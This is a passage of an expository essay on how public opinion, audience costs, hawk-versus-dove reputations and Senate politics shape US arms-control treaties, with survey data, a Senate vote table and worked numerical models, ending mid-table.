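Many respondents probably had no opinion of New START itself and reacted to the description they heard. Gallup also found that 40 percent considered it very important for Congress to finish with the treaty that year, well below the shares who said the same about tax cuts and unemployment benefits.

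Republican senators could also vote either way without defying their party's voters, since 38 percent of Republicans who had heard of the treaty favored ratification and 37 percent opposed it. Putnam expected publicity to draw in people who worry less about the failure of talks. Pew's figures show no sign of this. Opposition was 24 percent both among people who had heard a lot about the treaty and among those who had heard a little, while support was 62 percent in the first group and 51 percent in the second.

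Thirteen years later, little had changed. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf surveyed 1,000 American adults in autumn 2023 for *Americans support arms control talks with Russia and China* (2024). Only 15 percent knew what New START dealt with, and about half had never heard of it. After the researchers explained the treaty, 94 percent called it important for American security. Only 14 percent opposed negotiating a replacement with Russia. The same team also surveyed people in Britain, France, Germany and Poland, and Peace Research Center Prague's *New Report* (2024) puts support for a new treaty with Russia above 85 percent across all five countries.

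Public support for arms control does not bind a president. Days before New START expired in February 2026, a YouGov poll found that the vast majority of American voters wanted Trump to accept Putin's offer to keep the limits, according to Antiwar.com's *Poll* (2026). Trump let the treaty expire and said he preferred a new one. Voters who like arms control but rarely think about it are unlikely to choose a president on that basis, so elections usually put little pressure on negotiators. CSIS's *What does the American public think about US nuclear weapons policy?* notes that nuclear issues have been less salient since the end of the Cold War. The best evidence of public influence comes from the Cold War, when many more people were paying attention.

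### Kennedy and the test ban

By the early 1960s, Americans were afraid of fallout, the radioactive dust that open-air nuclear tests spread over great distances. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes a "full-blown fallout scare" across the country. On July 8, 1963, a week before American and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow to discuss a test ban, the pollster Louis Harris published a national survey in which 73% of respondents gave an agreement their cautious support (Harris, 1963, *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*).

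After only 12 days of talks, the negotiators agreed on July 25 to end nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. President John F. Kennedy defended the agreement on television the next evening, but he still had to win over the Senate. On August 7, he met a group of organizers, later known as the Citizens Committee, which included leading peace organizations. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and peace activist, coordinated their campaign. Kennedy told them that they were taking on a very tough job and had his total support, according to Waging Nonviolence (2013). The Senate approved the treaty in late September by 80 votes to 19, well above the required two-thirds.

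JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* credits Kennedy with convincing "a fearful public and a divided Senate" during those two months. Waging Nonviolence describes an even larger change, saying that polls in August showed 80 percent of the public against the treaty. That is hard to believe after Harris's survey, because opinion would have had to swing from 73 percent in favor to 80 percent against in about a month, while Kennedy was promoting the treaty on television. Some people who liked the idea of a ban may well have doubted the actual text, but Kennedy probably began with most of the public on his side.

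If so, the campaign's main achievement was to make existing support visible to senators. Constituents put pressure on senators, but Kennedy had helped organize it. In Putnam's terms, he used the public to enlarge his win-set after he had made the deal abroad. The campaign is good evidence that a leader can use public opinion, but weaker evidence that public opinion forced Kennedy to act.

The public may have had more influence on the decision to negotiate at all. Smetana and colleagues, following the historian Lawrence Wittner, credit public pressure with the pauses in testing of the late 1950s and the 1963 treaty. World opinion and pressure from allies appear among the concerns behind the American position in American documents collected by the National Security Archive. An essay in The New York Review of Books doubts that opinion alone would have been enough, and gives more weight to the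 shock of the Cuban missile crisis and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's need to escape the cost of the arms race. Wittner, in *Looking Back*, agrees that the crisis gave the talks new momentum, but also gives Cousins, a private citizen, a critical role in bringing the treaty about.

The treaty addressed the public's fear of fallout. It ended the tests that spread fallout most widely but allowed testing to continue underground, which also spared the Soviet Union the on-site inspections it disliked. Underground tests became routine and both countries went on developing new weapons, but the movement had grown out of a visible danger and lost much of its force once testing was out of sight. Boyer describes the years from 1963 to 1980 as a period of public apathy about nuclear weapons.

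### The freeze movement and Reagan

Mass protest returned in the early 1980s. The nuclear freeze campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each country able to verify that the other had stopped. In June 1982, as many as a million people gathered in New York to demand an end to the arms race. The House passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 to 149, but the Senate did not pass one.

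President Ronald Reagan rejected a freeze, arguing that it would lock in Soviet advantages, but he did open talks on intermediate-range missiles in Europe in November 1981 and on long-range weapons in June 1982. Smetana and colleagues write that the demonstrations added to the push to resume arms talks. This fits the long-range talks better, because Reagan proposed them in May 1982, when the freeze campaign was growing quickly. The talks on missiles in Europe began before the American movement reached its height, so they must partly have had other causes.

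Reagan carried 49 states in 1984 against Walter Mondale, who supported the nuclear freeze. This counts against the idea that voters punish leaders over arms control, but it doesn't rule out that fear of blame influenced Reagan. By then he had made his own proposals and could tell voters that he, too, wanted fewer nuclear weapons. If he had refused to negotiate at all, the issue might have hurt him more. We cannot tell from the election result whether he would have made the same proposals without pressure from the freeze movement.

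### Protest across borders

European publics had more influence on the talks about missiles in Europe. In 1979, NATO responded to Soviet SS-20 missiles by deciding to station new American missiles in Western Europe from 1983 and to offer Moscow negotiations in the meantime. Huge crowds marched against the plan in Bonn, London and other cities in October 1981. The following month, Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its own intermediate-range missiles.

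Knopf (1993), in *Beyond two-level games*, argues that pressure from Europe pushed the United States into this proposal, and that Putnam's framework doesn't account well for such pressure. Putnam does recognize that a negotiator can find silent allies abroad, as Carter did among German trade unions. But Knopf objects that the framework lumps together different kinds of cross-border connection and concentrates on how chief negotiators exploit them. It explains much less about what protesters, parties and officials can do across borders on their own initiative.

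Knopf separates three kinds of connection between countries. In a transgovernmental connection, officials in one government work with a faction inside another. In a transnational one, private groups in different countries work together. In a cross-level one, private actors in one country influence officials in another. Knopf adds the alliance as a third level of bargaining, because Reagan had to agree on a position with the European governments that would host the missiles before he could offer it to Moscow.

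European protests could influence American policy in two ways. They frightened allied governments, which pressed the Americans for a serious offer. They also helped some American officials in arguments with others, because supporters of the zero option could say that it would answer the protesters. The political scientist Kjell Goldmann had emphasized the pressure from allied governments. Knopf agrees but thinks the direct effect on Washington also mattered.

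Part of his evidence comes from interviews with 23 officials who had worked on arms control. Seventeen of them brought up the missile talks or European pressure without being asked. They knew he was studying domestic influences on arms control, which may have made them think of protest. But Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, who had no wish to give the protesters credit, also wrote in his memoirs that European public opinion was a major American concern. He blamed the Soviet Union for manipulating it.

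Knopf hypothesizes from the case that domestic groups can shape the agenda of international talks, and that some cross-border connections tend to produce large changes in the main parties' positions. Both hypotheses concern what governments propose. The protesters were much less successful at stopping the missiles. E. P. Thompson, a British historian and a founder of the antinuclear campaign, answered the zero option with "yes, but MORE." The first American missiles still arrived on schedule in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

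The treaty that Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987 went further than the 1981 offer. According to Brookings (2016), it eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, 2,692 missiles in all. Western protest helps explain why such a sweeping offer was available, but not why Moscow accepted in 1987 what it had refused in 1981. That change depended on Gorbachev.

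### Would the public punish a broken threat?

Leaders may also fear blame for breaking their word, whatever the public thinks of the policy. James Fearon based his theory of audience costs on this fear in a 1994 article on military crises. He argued that a public threat can create resolve in a leader and can also reveal existing resolve, since a bluffing leader would be reluctant to risk the embarrassment of backing down.

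Suppose a leader would lose 20 points by conceding an issue and 30 by fighting over it. The leader would rather concede. If a public threat adds an audience cost of 15 for backing down, the leader would lose 35 by conceding and would rather fight. An opponent who understands this has reason to give way. If both leaders have made such threats, each would lose more by backing down than by fighting, and they may go to war over something that neither thought worth a war. Fearon expected democracies to benefit most, because their voters can remove a leader.

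The effect depends on the size of the audience cost. An audience cost of 5 would raise the loss from conceding to only 25, and the leader would still back down. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, provided the first direct evidence that audience costs exist. He used survey experiments to compare reactions to a president who escalated a crisis and then backed down with reactions to one who stayed out. Respondents punished the empty threat under a wide range of conditions, and more heavily when the president had escalated further. But Trager (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, points out that Tomz did not compare this penalty with the political penalty for going to war. Without that comparison, we cannot tell whether the penalty for backing down is large enough to make a threat believable.

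In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in real crises after 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders usually kept their threats vague enough that they could back down. The public cared more about whether a policy worked than about whether it matched the leader's earlier words. Many citizens wanted their country to stand firm whether or not anyone had made a threat. The authoritarian governments being threatened did not reason about American or British politics in the way the theory assumes. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

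Audience costs may be hard to see in real crises, however. If leaders avoid bluffing whenever they expect a heavy penalty, historians will rarely find a leader who suffered one. This is a fair defense of the theory, but it also makes the theory hard to refute with historical evidence. Experiments avoid the problem because the researcher decides who makes an empty threat, but respondents read about one imaginary crisis and have little else to judge the leader by.

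A recent experiment bears on whether adversaries notice audience costs. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) asked 1,404 Americans about a foreign country that objects to an American military base in a neighboring state. In some versions its leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, while in others the leader made no threat. Respondents estimated the leader's approval at home to be 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat. The drop was about the same for a dictatorship (30.0 points) as for a democracy (27.1 points), which contradicts the idea that democracies have a special advantage. But the respondents were ordinary Americans asked directly about approval, and leaders may not consider it unprompted. Historians have found little sign that Khrushchev gave Kennedy's domestic politics much thought in 1962.

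None of this research tested promises about treaty terms, and the results may not carry over. Suppose a president vows never to accept a limit on missile defenses, but accepts one in return for deep Russian cuts. If Snyder and Borghard are right that people care mainly about substance, a public that likes arms control may forgive the broken promise. The Russians could anticipate this, and would then have little reason to treat the vow as a constraint. A promise should constrain a president more when voters or senators already dislike the concession.

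### Who leads whom?

People who know little about a treaty often base their opinion on signals from politicians, officials or experts they trust, which political scientists call elite cues. In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) tested these cues on the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans nuclear weapons outright and which the United States opposes. They surveyed about 1,200 Americans in August 2019. One group read no argument against the treaty, and each of the others read one of four messages opposing it.

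| Message against the treaty | Change in support for joining |
|---|---|
| Officials: the treaty is weakly enforced and verified | −19.1 points |
| Officials: the country needs nuclear weapons for protection | −17.0 points |
| A group cue, about the views of peers instead of officials | −10.4 points |
| Officials: the treaty would undermine the existing Non-Proliferation Treaty | −8.4 points |

The figures come from *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)* by Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), who reran the analysis and found no serious errors. The smallest effect is borderline, since its margin of error just about reaches zero. Democrats responded most to the argument about weak enforcement, and Republicans to the one about security. Daarstad and colleagues also found that women began with more support for the treaty than men, 72 percent against 58, and lost more of it after reading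 the messages.

None of the messages did much to change people's general opposition to nuclear arms. Americans seem fairly steady in their view that fewer nuclear weapons would be better, but much less so in their views of any particular treaty. Respondents read only one side of the argument, though, and in a real ratification fight they would hear from supporters too. In their reply, *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2023) also wonder whether the effects would be the same after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and its repeated nuclear threats.

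Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2025), in *Public support for arms control in the third nuclear age*, extend the argument to arms control in general. They combined their five-country survey with an experiment on elite cues in the United States and Britain. Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on public support for arms control* summarizes their theory that arms control is so technical that most people judge treaties by simple rules of thumb. Experts and politicians can therefore shift opinion by appealing to those rules. Fear of cheating is a likely basis for such appeals. In the 2023 survey, more than a third of respondents in each country chose it as the strongest reason against a new treaty with Russia, even though most respondents wanted one.

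The public can also influence officials. In *Atomic Responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin, Herzog and colleagues asked American and British government employees and British members of parliament to imagine advising their country's leader after an Iranian chemical attack had killed thousands of their country's troops. Some read that 81 percent of the public would support a nuclear response, while others read that 81 percent would oppose one.

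| Likely to advise a nuclear strike on Iran | Public opposed | Public in favor |
|---|---|---|
| US government employees | 34% | 57% |
| UK government employees | 26% | 42% |
| UK members of parliament | 19% | 35% |

The difference among members of parliament fell just short of statistical significance, probably because only 103 took part. Public opinion mattered less in a second scenario, in which North Korea had already used nuclear weapons. In a third, participants judged how likely India was to retaliate against a Pakistani nuclear attack. Among the American employees, 61 percent thought retaliation likely when the Indian public opposed it, and 82 percent when the public favored it. Officials therefore consider public opinion in other countries when they predict what a foreign leader will do. That gives some support to the Schelling conjecture, which holds only if the other side notices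 a constraint and believes in it.

These experiments concern the use of nuclear weapons, a far more dramatic decision than a limit on warheads. They also showed officials a single poll result with a large majority on one side. But a president looking for guidance on New START in 2010 would have found polls showing anywhere from 51 to 82 percent in favor, depending on the pollster.

Elizabeth Saunders, a co-author of *The Ratification Premium*, is among the scholars who argue that even democratic leaders can get around voters by making deals with other elites. Kreps and colleagues leave voters out of their model of treaty ratification, reasoning that most people do not follow the details or consider the issue pressing. The president also knows much more about the weapons and the rival than the public or most of Congress. That leaves a few defense specialists in Congress and the military chiefs,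 whose opinions other senators take seriously, to challenge the president's account. On this view, a president who wants a treaty should worry about them first.

New START fits this argument well. The early 1980s fit it less well, because protests in Europe influenced what American officials were willing to propose. Even then, the protests worked largely through elites. Allied governments feared for their political survival, and officials in Washington used the protests to win arguments with colleagues. Fallout and the arrival of missiles near people's homes had also made nuclear policy visible to the public in a way that a ceiling on deployed warheads does not.

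Elites are powerful partly because they can rouse the public. A senator who accuses the president of trusting cheaters appeals to a worry that many supporters of arms control already have. The president may meet the senator's demands just to keep him quiet, and polls would not show that the public had played any part.

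## Does it take a hawk to make peace?

Accusations of trusting cheaters hurt some presidents more than others. Richard Nixon had been a fierce anti-communist for more than two decades when he flew to Beijing in February 1972 and met Mao Zedong. The United States had refused to recognize China's communist government since 1949. The visit ended with a joint statement calling for progress toward normal relations, and it was popular with American voters. It led to the saying that only Nixon could go to China, meaning that a hawk can make peace with a rival more easily than a dove can. Mao apparently agreed, as *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025) reports that he told Nixon he preferred rightists because "those on the right can do what those on the left talk about."

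Taken literally, the saying is wrong. Nixon needed no Senate vote for the joint statement, and Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, established full diplomatic relations in 1979. But other hawks have surprised people too. Israel's prime minister Menachem Begin had opposed trading land for peace for ten years before agreeing to return the whole Sinai peninsula to Egypt.

### Why voters might believe a hawk

Cukierman and Tommasi (1998), in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, explain why hawks sometimes make peace. A leader can judge better than voters whether a rival is ready for a bargain. When a dove proposes one, voters can't tell whether the rival has changed or the dove would have proposed it anyway. Because a hawk dislikes concessions, a hawk's proposal is better evidence that conditions have changed.

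Suppose conditions are right for a deal in 30 situations out of 100, and voters can't tell which 30. They will support a deal only if they think it is more likely than not to be sound. A dove proposes a deal every time. A moderate hawk usually proposes one when conditions are right and occasionally, by mistake, when they aren't. An extreme hawk hardly ever proposes one.

| Leader | Proposals when conditions are right (30 cases) | Proposals when they are wrong (70 cases) | Chance that a proposal is sound |
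|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Moderate hawk | 18 | 7 | 72% |
| Extreme hawk | 3 | 0 | 100% |

The dove's proposal leaves voters' estimate of the chance that conditions are right at 30 percent, and they reject it. The moderate hawk's proposal raises that estimate to 72 percent, and they accept. But the hawk's advantage depends on the voters' initial doubts. If conditions were right in 60 cases out of 100, voters would accept the dove's proposals too.

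The doubters also have to be open to persuasion. Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, distinguish issues that depend on information, where everyone could in principle agree, from issues that depend on values, where they could not. A hawk can reassure people who fear that the Soviet Union will cheat, but has no new information for people who reject any dealings with communists on principle. In a treaty fight the doubters are often senators rather than voters, and Kreps and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why dovish presidents have to give more in return for Senate votes.

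In Cukierman and Tommasi's model, policies lie on a line from dovish to hawkish. Events abroad move everyone's preferred policy by the same amount. Each party's position also shifts because of internal quarrels that voters can't observe. When the governing party proposes something new before an election, voters have to guess how much of the change comes from events abroad and how much from quarrels within the party.

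Suppose doves normally want a policy of 40, the middle voter 50 and hawks 60. The rival then becomes so conciliatory that everyone, if fully informed, would want a policy 20 points more dovish. The party in office proposes its new ideal, but voters attribute only half of the change to events, so the middle voter moves from 50 to 40. A hawkish government proposes 40 and wins. A dovish government proposes 20 and loses the middle voter to the hawks, who would be expected to choose about 50, which is closer to 40. With full information, the middle voter would have wanted 30 and found the two governments' proposals equally good.

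If events had called for a change of only 2 points, the dovish government's proposal would have been 11 points from what the middle voter wanted, and the hawks' proposal 10 points. The dove's handicap therefore grows with the size of the change. In a 1995 draft, Cukierman and Tommasi conclude that unlikely leaders are more likely to carry out a policy change when it is large, rare and in need of majority support. If upheavals abroad were common, voters would find a dove's explanation easier to believe.

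### How large the advantage is

Until recently the evidence came mostly from famous cases, and Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, call it mixed. They tested the idea with survey experiments. In one of these (Mattes and Weeks 2018), a representative sample of 1,200 Americans read in spring 2017 about a fictional President Richards in 2027. Some read that Richards was a hawk and others that he was a dove. The researchers also varied his party at random so that respondents' feelings about the parties would not distort the comparison.

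Relations with China were tense, and the two countries were competing in the Arctic. In half of the versions Richards withdrew troops and canceled military exercises there, and in the other half he left things as they were.

| | Dove | Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in disapproval after the gesture, compared with doing nothing | 35 points | 12 points |
| Effect if China responded with friendship | Still a penalty | A gain in approval |
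| Effect if China took advantage | A larger penalty | A smaller penalty |

The hawk's advantage was 23 percentage points (35 minus 12), but the hawk lost support too. Only a hawk whose gesture succeeded ended up more popular than a president who did nothing.

Mattes and Weeks found two reasons for the difference. Respondents were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when a hawk chose it, as Cukierman and Tommasi's theory predicts. Respondents also came to see the hawk as a moderate, an effect Kenneth Schultz had proposed in a 2005 model of leaders who risk peace offers. As Goldfien summarizes the argument, diplomacy moves the leader of a hawkish party toward the center, where the median voter is. A dove who makes the same offer moves no closer to the center and may look soft.

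The 23 points probably overstate what a hawk would gain in an arms control negotiation. President Richards withdrew troops and got nothing in return at the time, whereas a treaty binds both countries. Americans also say in polls that they like arms control, so a dove who proposes a treaty may face less suspicion at the start. The researchers also told respondents what kind of president Richards was, while real voters have to work this out from a politician's record and party, and perhaps from stereotypes. Schwartz (2021) suggests that women leaders may avoid peace initiatives because voters already expect them to be weak on national security.

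Experts can disagree about whether a particular president counts as a hawk. Before Donald Trump met North Korea's leader Kim Jong Un in 2018, Mattes and Weeks thought that Trump's threats of "fire and fury" might make a deal easier to sell at home. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz doubted that he had a hawk's advantage. The same doubt applies to any AI deal he might make.

### Would the reputation wear out?

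The theory seems to undermine itself. If hawks regularly made peace, voters would stop regarding them as hawks, and the advantage would disappear.

In the example with 100 situations, suppose the moderate hawk notices that successful peacemaking is popular and starts making proposals more freely. The hawk now makes them in 27 of the cases where conditions are right and 35 of those where they are wrong, so the chance that a proposal is sound falls from 72 percent to 44 percent (27 out of 62). Once voters realize this, they reject the hawk's proposals too.

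Voters can't observe whether conditions are right for peace, but they can count a leader's proposals and see how earlier deals turned out. A hawk who makes many agreements may therefore come to look like a dove, even if every agreement was sound and the hawk deserves to keep the voters' trust.

Cukierman and Tommasi have two answers to this. They expect reversals to be infrequent, because in their model only extreme and unlikely events lead to one. A leader who wins reelection must also carry out the proposal, so a hawk who exaggerates a rival's goodwill to win votes is stuck with a policy that hawks dislike. That protects the signal as long as the hawk cares enough about policy, but less well if the hawk would do almost anything to stay in office.

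The second effect that Mattes and Weeks found is more fragile. When voters reward a hawk for turning out to be a moderate, they revise their opinion of the hawk and can't be surprised in the same way again. Ronald Reagan began his presidency as a hard-liner and ended it as a strong supporter of arms control. By then he presumably had less to gain from surprising people, although his early record may still have reassured conservatives. Because the experiment covered a single gesture, it doesn't show how quickly the advantage fades. Still, the advantage can't be permanent, which suggests that a hawk should save it for an important agreement.

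### A hawk has less reason to try

Voters trust a hawk's peace proposals because hawks make so few. In the earlier example, the moderate hawk misses 12 of the 30 chances for a sound deal and the extreme hawk misses 27. The dove would take all 30, along with 70 bad deals, if voters allowed it. The leader who could most easily win support for an agreement may therefore never seek one.

This may be why moderate hawks do best in the theoretical literature. In *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, Melnick and Smith (2022) count Schultz's model among several studies that predict hawks, especially moderate ones, are most likely to bring about lasting cooperation. In the example, the moderate hawk makes 18 sound deals with the voters' consent, the extreme hawk makes 3, and the dove makes none.

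*The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation* estimates that hawks were more likely than doves to start international crises between 1919 and 2001. The difference was larger when leaders were secure in office than when they were in danger of losing it. This suggests that leaders tend to follow their own inclinations when their position is safe, and that political danger makes hawks and doves behave more alike. Starting a crisis is not the same as declining to negotiate, but leaders who are quicker to make threats seem unlikely to also be quicker to offer concessions.

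Trager found in experiments on crisis bargaining that politicians gain from acting according to their party's type in Congress and against it in the White House. This gives a Republican president a reason to make peace and a Democratic one a reason to be tough. Friedman (2022) finds an incentive against peacemaking for both parties, because voters associate hawkish positions with strong leadership. This association helps hawkish candidates even after he controls for how closely their policies match what voters want. A hawk who makes peace may therefore look more moderate but also risks looking weaker.

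Doves also adapt to their handicap. Goldfien cites research suggesting that dovish presidents pursue diplomacy with rivals when comfortably ahead in the polls. If doves make offers mainly when it is politically safe, their offers will seem to do them little political harm, and a simple comparison of past hawks and doves will understate the hawk's advantage.

### Whom would the other side rather face?

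A rival government has to decide whether an offer is sincere and whether the leader who makes it can deliver. A hawk is more likely to be able to deliver, which was Mao's point. But a dove's offer seems more sincere, because a friendly gesture from a lifelong enemy may be a trick. A hawk's surprising offer of peace can reassure voters at home and still alarm people abroad.

Goldfien argues that elections determine how much a leader's credibility at home matters relative to the leader's desire for peace. Leaders who answer to voters have to convince them, so credibility matters a great deal. Without competitive elections, leaders can do without it, and their desire for peace matters most. He therefore expects hawks to do best in democracies and doves in autocracies, and expects each side to prefer negotiating with that kind of partner.

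Goldfien's two cases fit this well. Reagan, a hawk, dealt with Mikhail Gorbachev, a dove who did not have to win a competitive election, and Begin dealt with Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat. Goldfien finds that Gorbachev and Sadat understood the value of a partner who could win support at home, while Reagan and Begin were drawn to partners who plainly wanted an agreement. But he chose two successes with the same pairing, so although they illustrate how such a partnership can work, we can't tell from them whether other pairings fail more often.

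The labels are open to dispute. Goldfien classifies Sadat as a dove, but Cukierman and Tommasi's 1995 draft lists him among the hawks because he had launched a fairly effective military campaign against Israel before he made peace with it. A theory about hawks and doves is hard to test if the same man can count as either, and researchers risk choosing the label after they know the outcome.

Doves may also get better terms than their reputation suggests. In *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation*, Clare (2014) argues that a dove gains bargaining leverage from a hawkish opposition at home. As in Hayes and Smith's model, the other government has reason to concede more now rather than face a hawk later. A hawk with a dovish opposition has no such leverage, and the other government may wait for a dove to take office.

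### Hawks who refuse good deals

Melnick and Smith turn this concern about the next leader into a model of bargaining before an election. A foreign government asks the home country for concessions in return for a cooperative project. The home country's leader accepts or refuses, voters choose between a hawk and a dove, and the winner can then try to renegotiate.

In their numerical example, the foreign government can ask for a concession of one-third or two-thirds of everything it wants. Each leader's loss from a concession is the square of its size, so giving up two-thirds is four times as bad as giving up one-third. The dove values the project at 0.5 and gains from either deal. The hawk values it at 0.25, so it has a net gain of 0.14 from the smaller concession and a net loss of 0.19 from the larger one.

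Unlike the dove, the hawk is willing to walk away from the larger deal. The table shows the results when voters anticipate what each candidate would do after the election, assuming the race would otherwise be even.

| Signed before the election | Concession after it if the dove wins | Concession after it if the hawk wins | Hawk's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | Two-thirds | One-third | 83% |
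| One-third | One-third | One-third | 50% |
| Two-thirds | Two-thirds | None | 94% |

If the leaders sign nothing, the foreign government will demand as much as it can get from the winner after the election, and it can get more from a dove. If they sign the one-third deal, neither candidate would abandon it, so voters have no reason to prefer the hawk. If they sign the two-thirds deal, a hawk can threaten to leave it, and the foreign government gives in because it would rather have the project without any concessions than lose it.

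A hawkish president who wants above all to be reelected therefore refuses the one-third deal, although both governments would be better off with it than with nothing. Signing it would cut the hawk's chance of winning from 83 to 50 percent. In the extreme case, which Melnick and Smith consider less plausible, the hawk accepts the two-thirds deal, intending to overturn it after the election. A dove in office has the opposite incentive, because the one-third deal removes the hawk's advantage and raises the dove's chance of winning from 17 to 50 percent. The dove may thus negotiate a better agreement than the hawk would.

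The results differ when voters judge the incumbent's record instead of looking ahead. Hawkish voters then punish a dove for conceding two-thirds, so the dove has to bargain harder, much as Schelling expected of a negotiator with a strict legislature. Dovish voters may reward a hawk for a concession the hawk dislikes. When an election is near, the foreign government often does best to offer nothing and wait for the result.

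The hawk's power to renegotiate depends on the foreign government preferring any deal to none. Melnick and Smith illustrate their argument with the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, but that case also shows how the threat to withdraw can fail. Trump campaigned against the agreement, withdrew from it in May 2018 and promised a more comprehensive one. Iran had not agreed to one when he left office in January 2021, and later that year Iranians elected Ebrahim Raisi, a more hawkish president who wanted greater relief from sanctions.

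A hawk's main advantage is that people who can't check a leader's claims are more likely to believe a concession is wise when a hawk recommends it. The 23 points that Mattes and Weeks measured are the best estimate of this advantage among American voters, but they apply to one gesture and probably not to a whole series. They don't measure how often hawks reach agreements compared with doves. Hawks could easily reach fewer if they seldom want a deal, if the rival distrusts them, or if refusing a deal wins them votes.

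## What does it cost to get an arms treaty through the US Senate?

A president without a hawk's reputation can still win over suspicious senators by giving them something they want. Kreps and colleagues use the term "ratification premium" for the extra side payments, usually in military spending, that a dovish president must make to get an arms treaty approved. They suggest that Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat who lost to Nixon in 1968, could also have gone to China, as Nixon did, but would have had to make larger concessions at home.

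### How the Senate has voted

The table lists the main arms treaties with Moscow since 1963, along with the 1996 global ban on nuclear tests. D stands for Democrats and R for Republicans.

| Agreement | Signed by | Senate vote | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Kennedy (D), 1963 | 80–19 in 1963 | 11 D, 8 R |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (SALT I) | Nixon (R), 1972 | 88–2 in 1972 | 1 D, 1 R |
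| Interim Agreement (SALT I) | Nixon (R), 1972 | 88–2 in 1972 | 2 D |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Nixon (R), 1974 | 98–0 in 1990 | None |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | Ford (R), 1976 | 98–0 in 1990 | None |
| SALT II | Carter (D), 1979 | No vote | – |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Reagan (R), 1987 | 93–5 in 1988 | 1 D, 4 R |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty | G. H. W. Bush (R), 1990 | 90–4 in 1991 | 4 R |
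| START I | G. H. W. Bush (R), 1991 | 93–6 in 1992 | 1 D, 5 R |
| START II | G. H. W. Bush (R), 1993 | 87–4 in 1996 | 4 R |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Clinton (D), 1996 | 48–51 in 1999 | 51, no Democrats |
| Moscow Treaty | G. W. Bush (R), 2002 | 95–0 in 2003 | None |
| New START | Obama (D), 2010 | 71–26 in 2010 | 26 R |

Some of these dates differ from those in Kreps and colleagues' table, which puts the START I vote in 1994, under Bill Clinton. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress* (1992) shows that senators voted on October 1, 1992, when George H. W. Bush was president.

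No agreement in the table signed by a Republican president drew more than six votes against. Of the four that Democrats signed, the Senate approved two, with 19 and 26 votes against, rejected one and never voted on the other. Kreps and colleagues, who also count two global treaties from the 1960s, find no statistically significant difference between the parties' success rates. With so few treaties, though, only a huge difference would be significant.

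The pattern exists because Democratic senators have usually voted for arms control, whichever party held the presidency. A Republican president therefore starts with most of the opposition's votes, while a Democratic president has to win over Republicans, who are harder to persuade.

START II suggests that it also matters who negotiated the treaty. Bush signed it in his last weeks in office, and the Senate voted on it three years later, under Clinton, at the start of a presidential election year. The Republican majority could have denied Clinton a success, but the Congressional Record (1996) lists only four senators against, all Republicans. A Republican signature did not always help so much, as 26 Republicans voted in 1997 against the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Bush's administration had also signed.

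### Why a legislator distrusts a dove

Kreps and colleagues built a model to explain why Democrats have a harder time getting arms treaties through the Senate. It has three American players: the president, who negotiates the treaty; the pivotal legislator, whose vote decides whether it passes; and the endorser, a well-informed legislator whose support signals to colleagues that the deal is safe. The president and the endorser know whether the rival will keep its promises, but the pivotal legislator does not.

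Each country devotes some share of its resources to the military. Call the American share m_D and the rival's share m_F. An American politician's satisfaction with the outcome is

(1 − m_D) + γ · m_D / (m_D + m_F)

The first part is what the country has left for everything else. The fraction is America's share of the two countries' combined military effort, which determines how much it gets of whatever they are competing for. γ (gamma) measures how much the politician cares about that competition, so hawks have a higher γ than doves.

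A small increase in military effort costs the same amount of other goods. It also raises the second part of the formula, at a rate of γ·m_F / (m_D + m_F)². The politician wants more effort until that rate falls to 1, which happens when (m_D + m_F)² = γ·m_F. The politician's ideal effort is therefore

m_D = √(γ·m_F) − m_F

Suppose the United States devotes 0.2 of its resources to the military and the rival devotes 0.1. A hawk with γ = 0.9 wants √0.09 − 0.1 = 0.2, which is what the country already spends. A dove with γ = 0.4 wants √0.04 − 0.1 = 0.1, or half as much. If the rival cut its effort to 0.05, the hawk's ideal would fall to about 0.16 and the dove's to about 0.09. The hawk therefore wants to cut only if the rival does, while the dove wants to cut by about half whether or not the rival does.

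The dove's ideal hardly moves because the dove's γ of 0.4 is exactly four times the m_F of 0.1, which is the edge of the model. In their appendix, Kreps and colleagues assume that γ is more than four times m_F, so that nobody responds to a rival's cut by wanting to spend more.

Suppose a treaty requires both countries to halve their effort, the United States to 0.1 and the rival to 0.05. If the rival cheats, its effort stays at 0.1.

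| Satisfaction with the outcome | Hawk (γ = 0.9) | Dove (γ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1.40 | 1.07 |
| Treaty, and the rival complies | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| Treaty, and the rival cheats | 1.35 | 1.10 |

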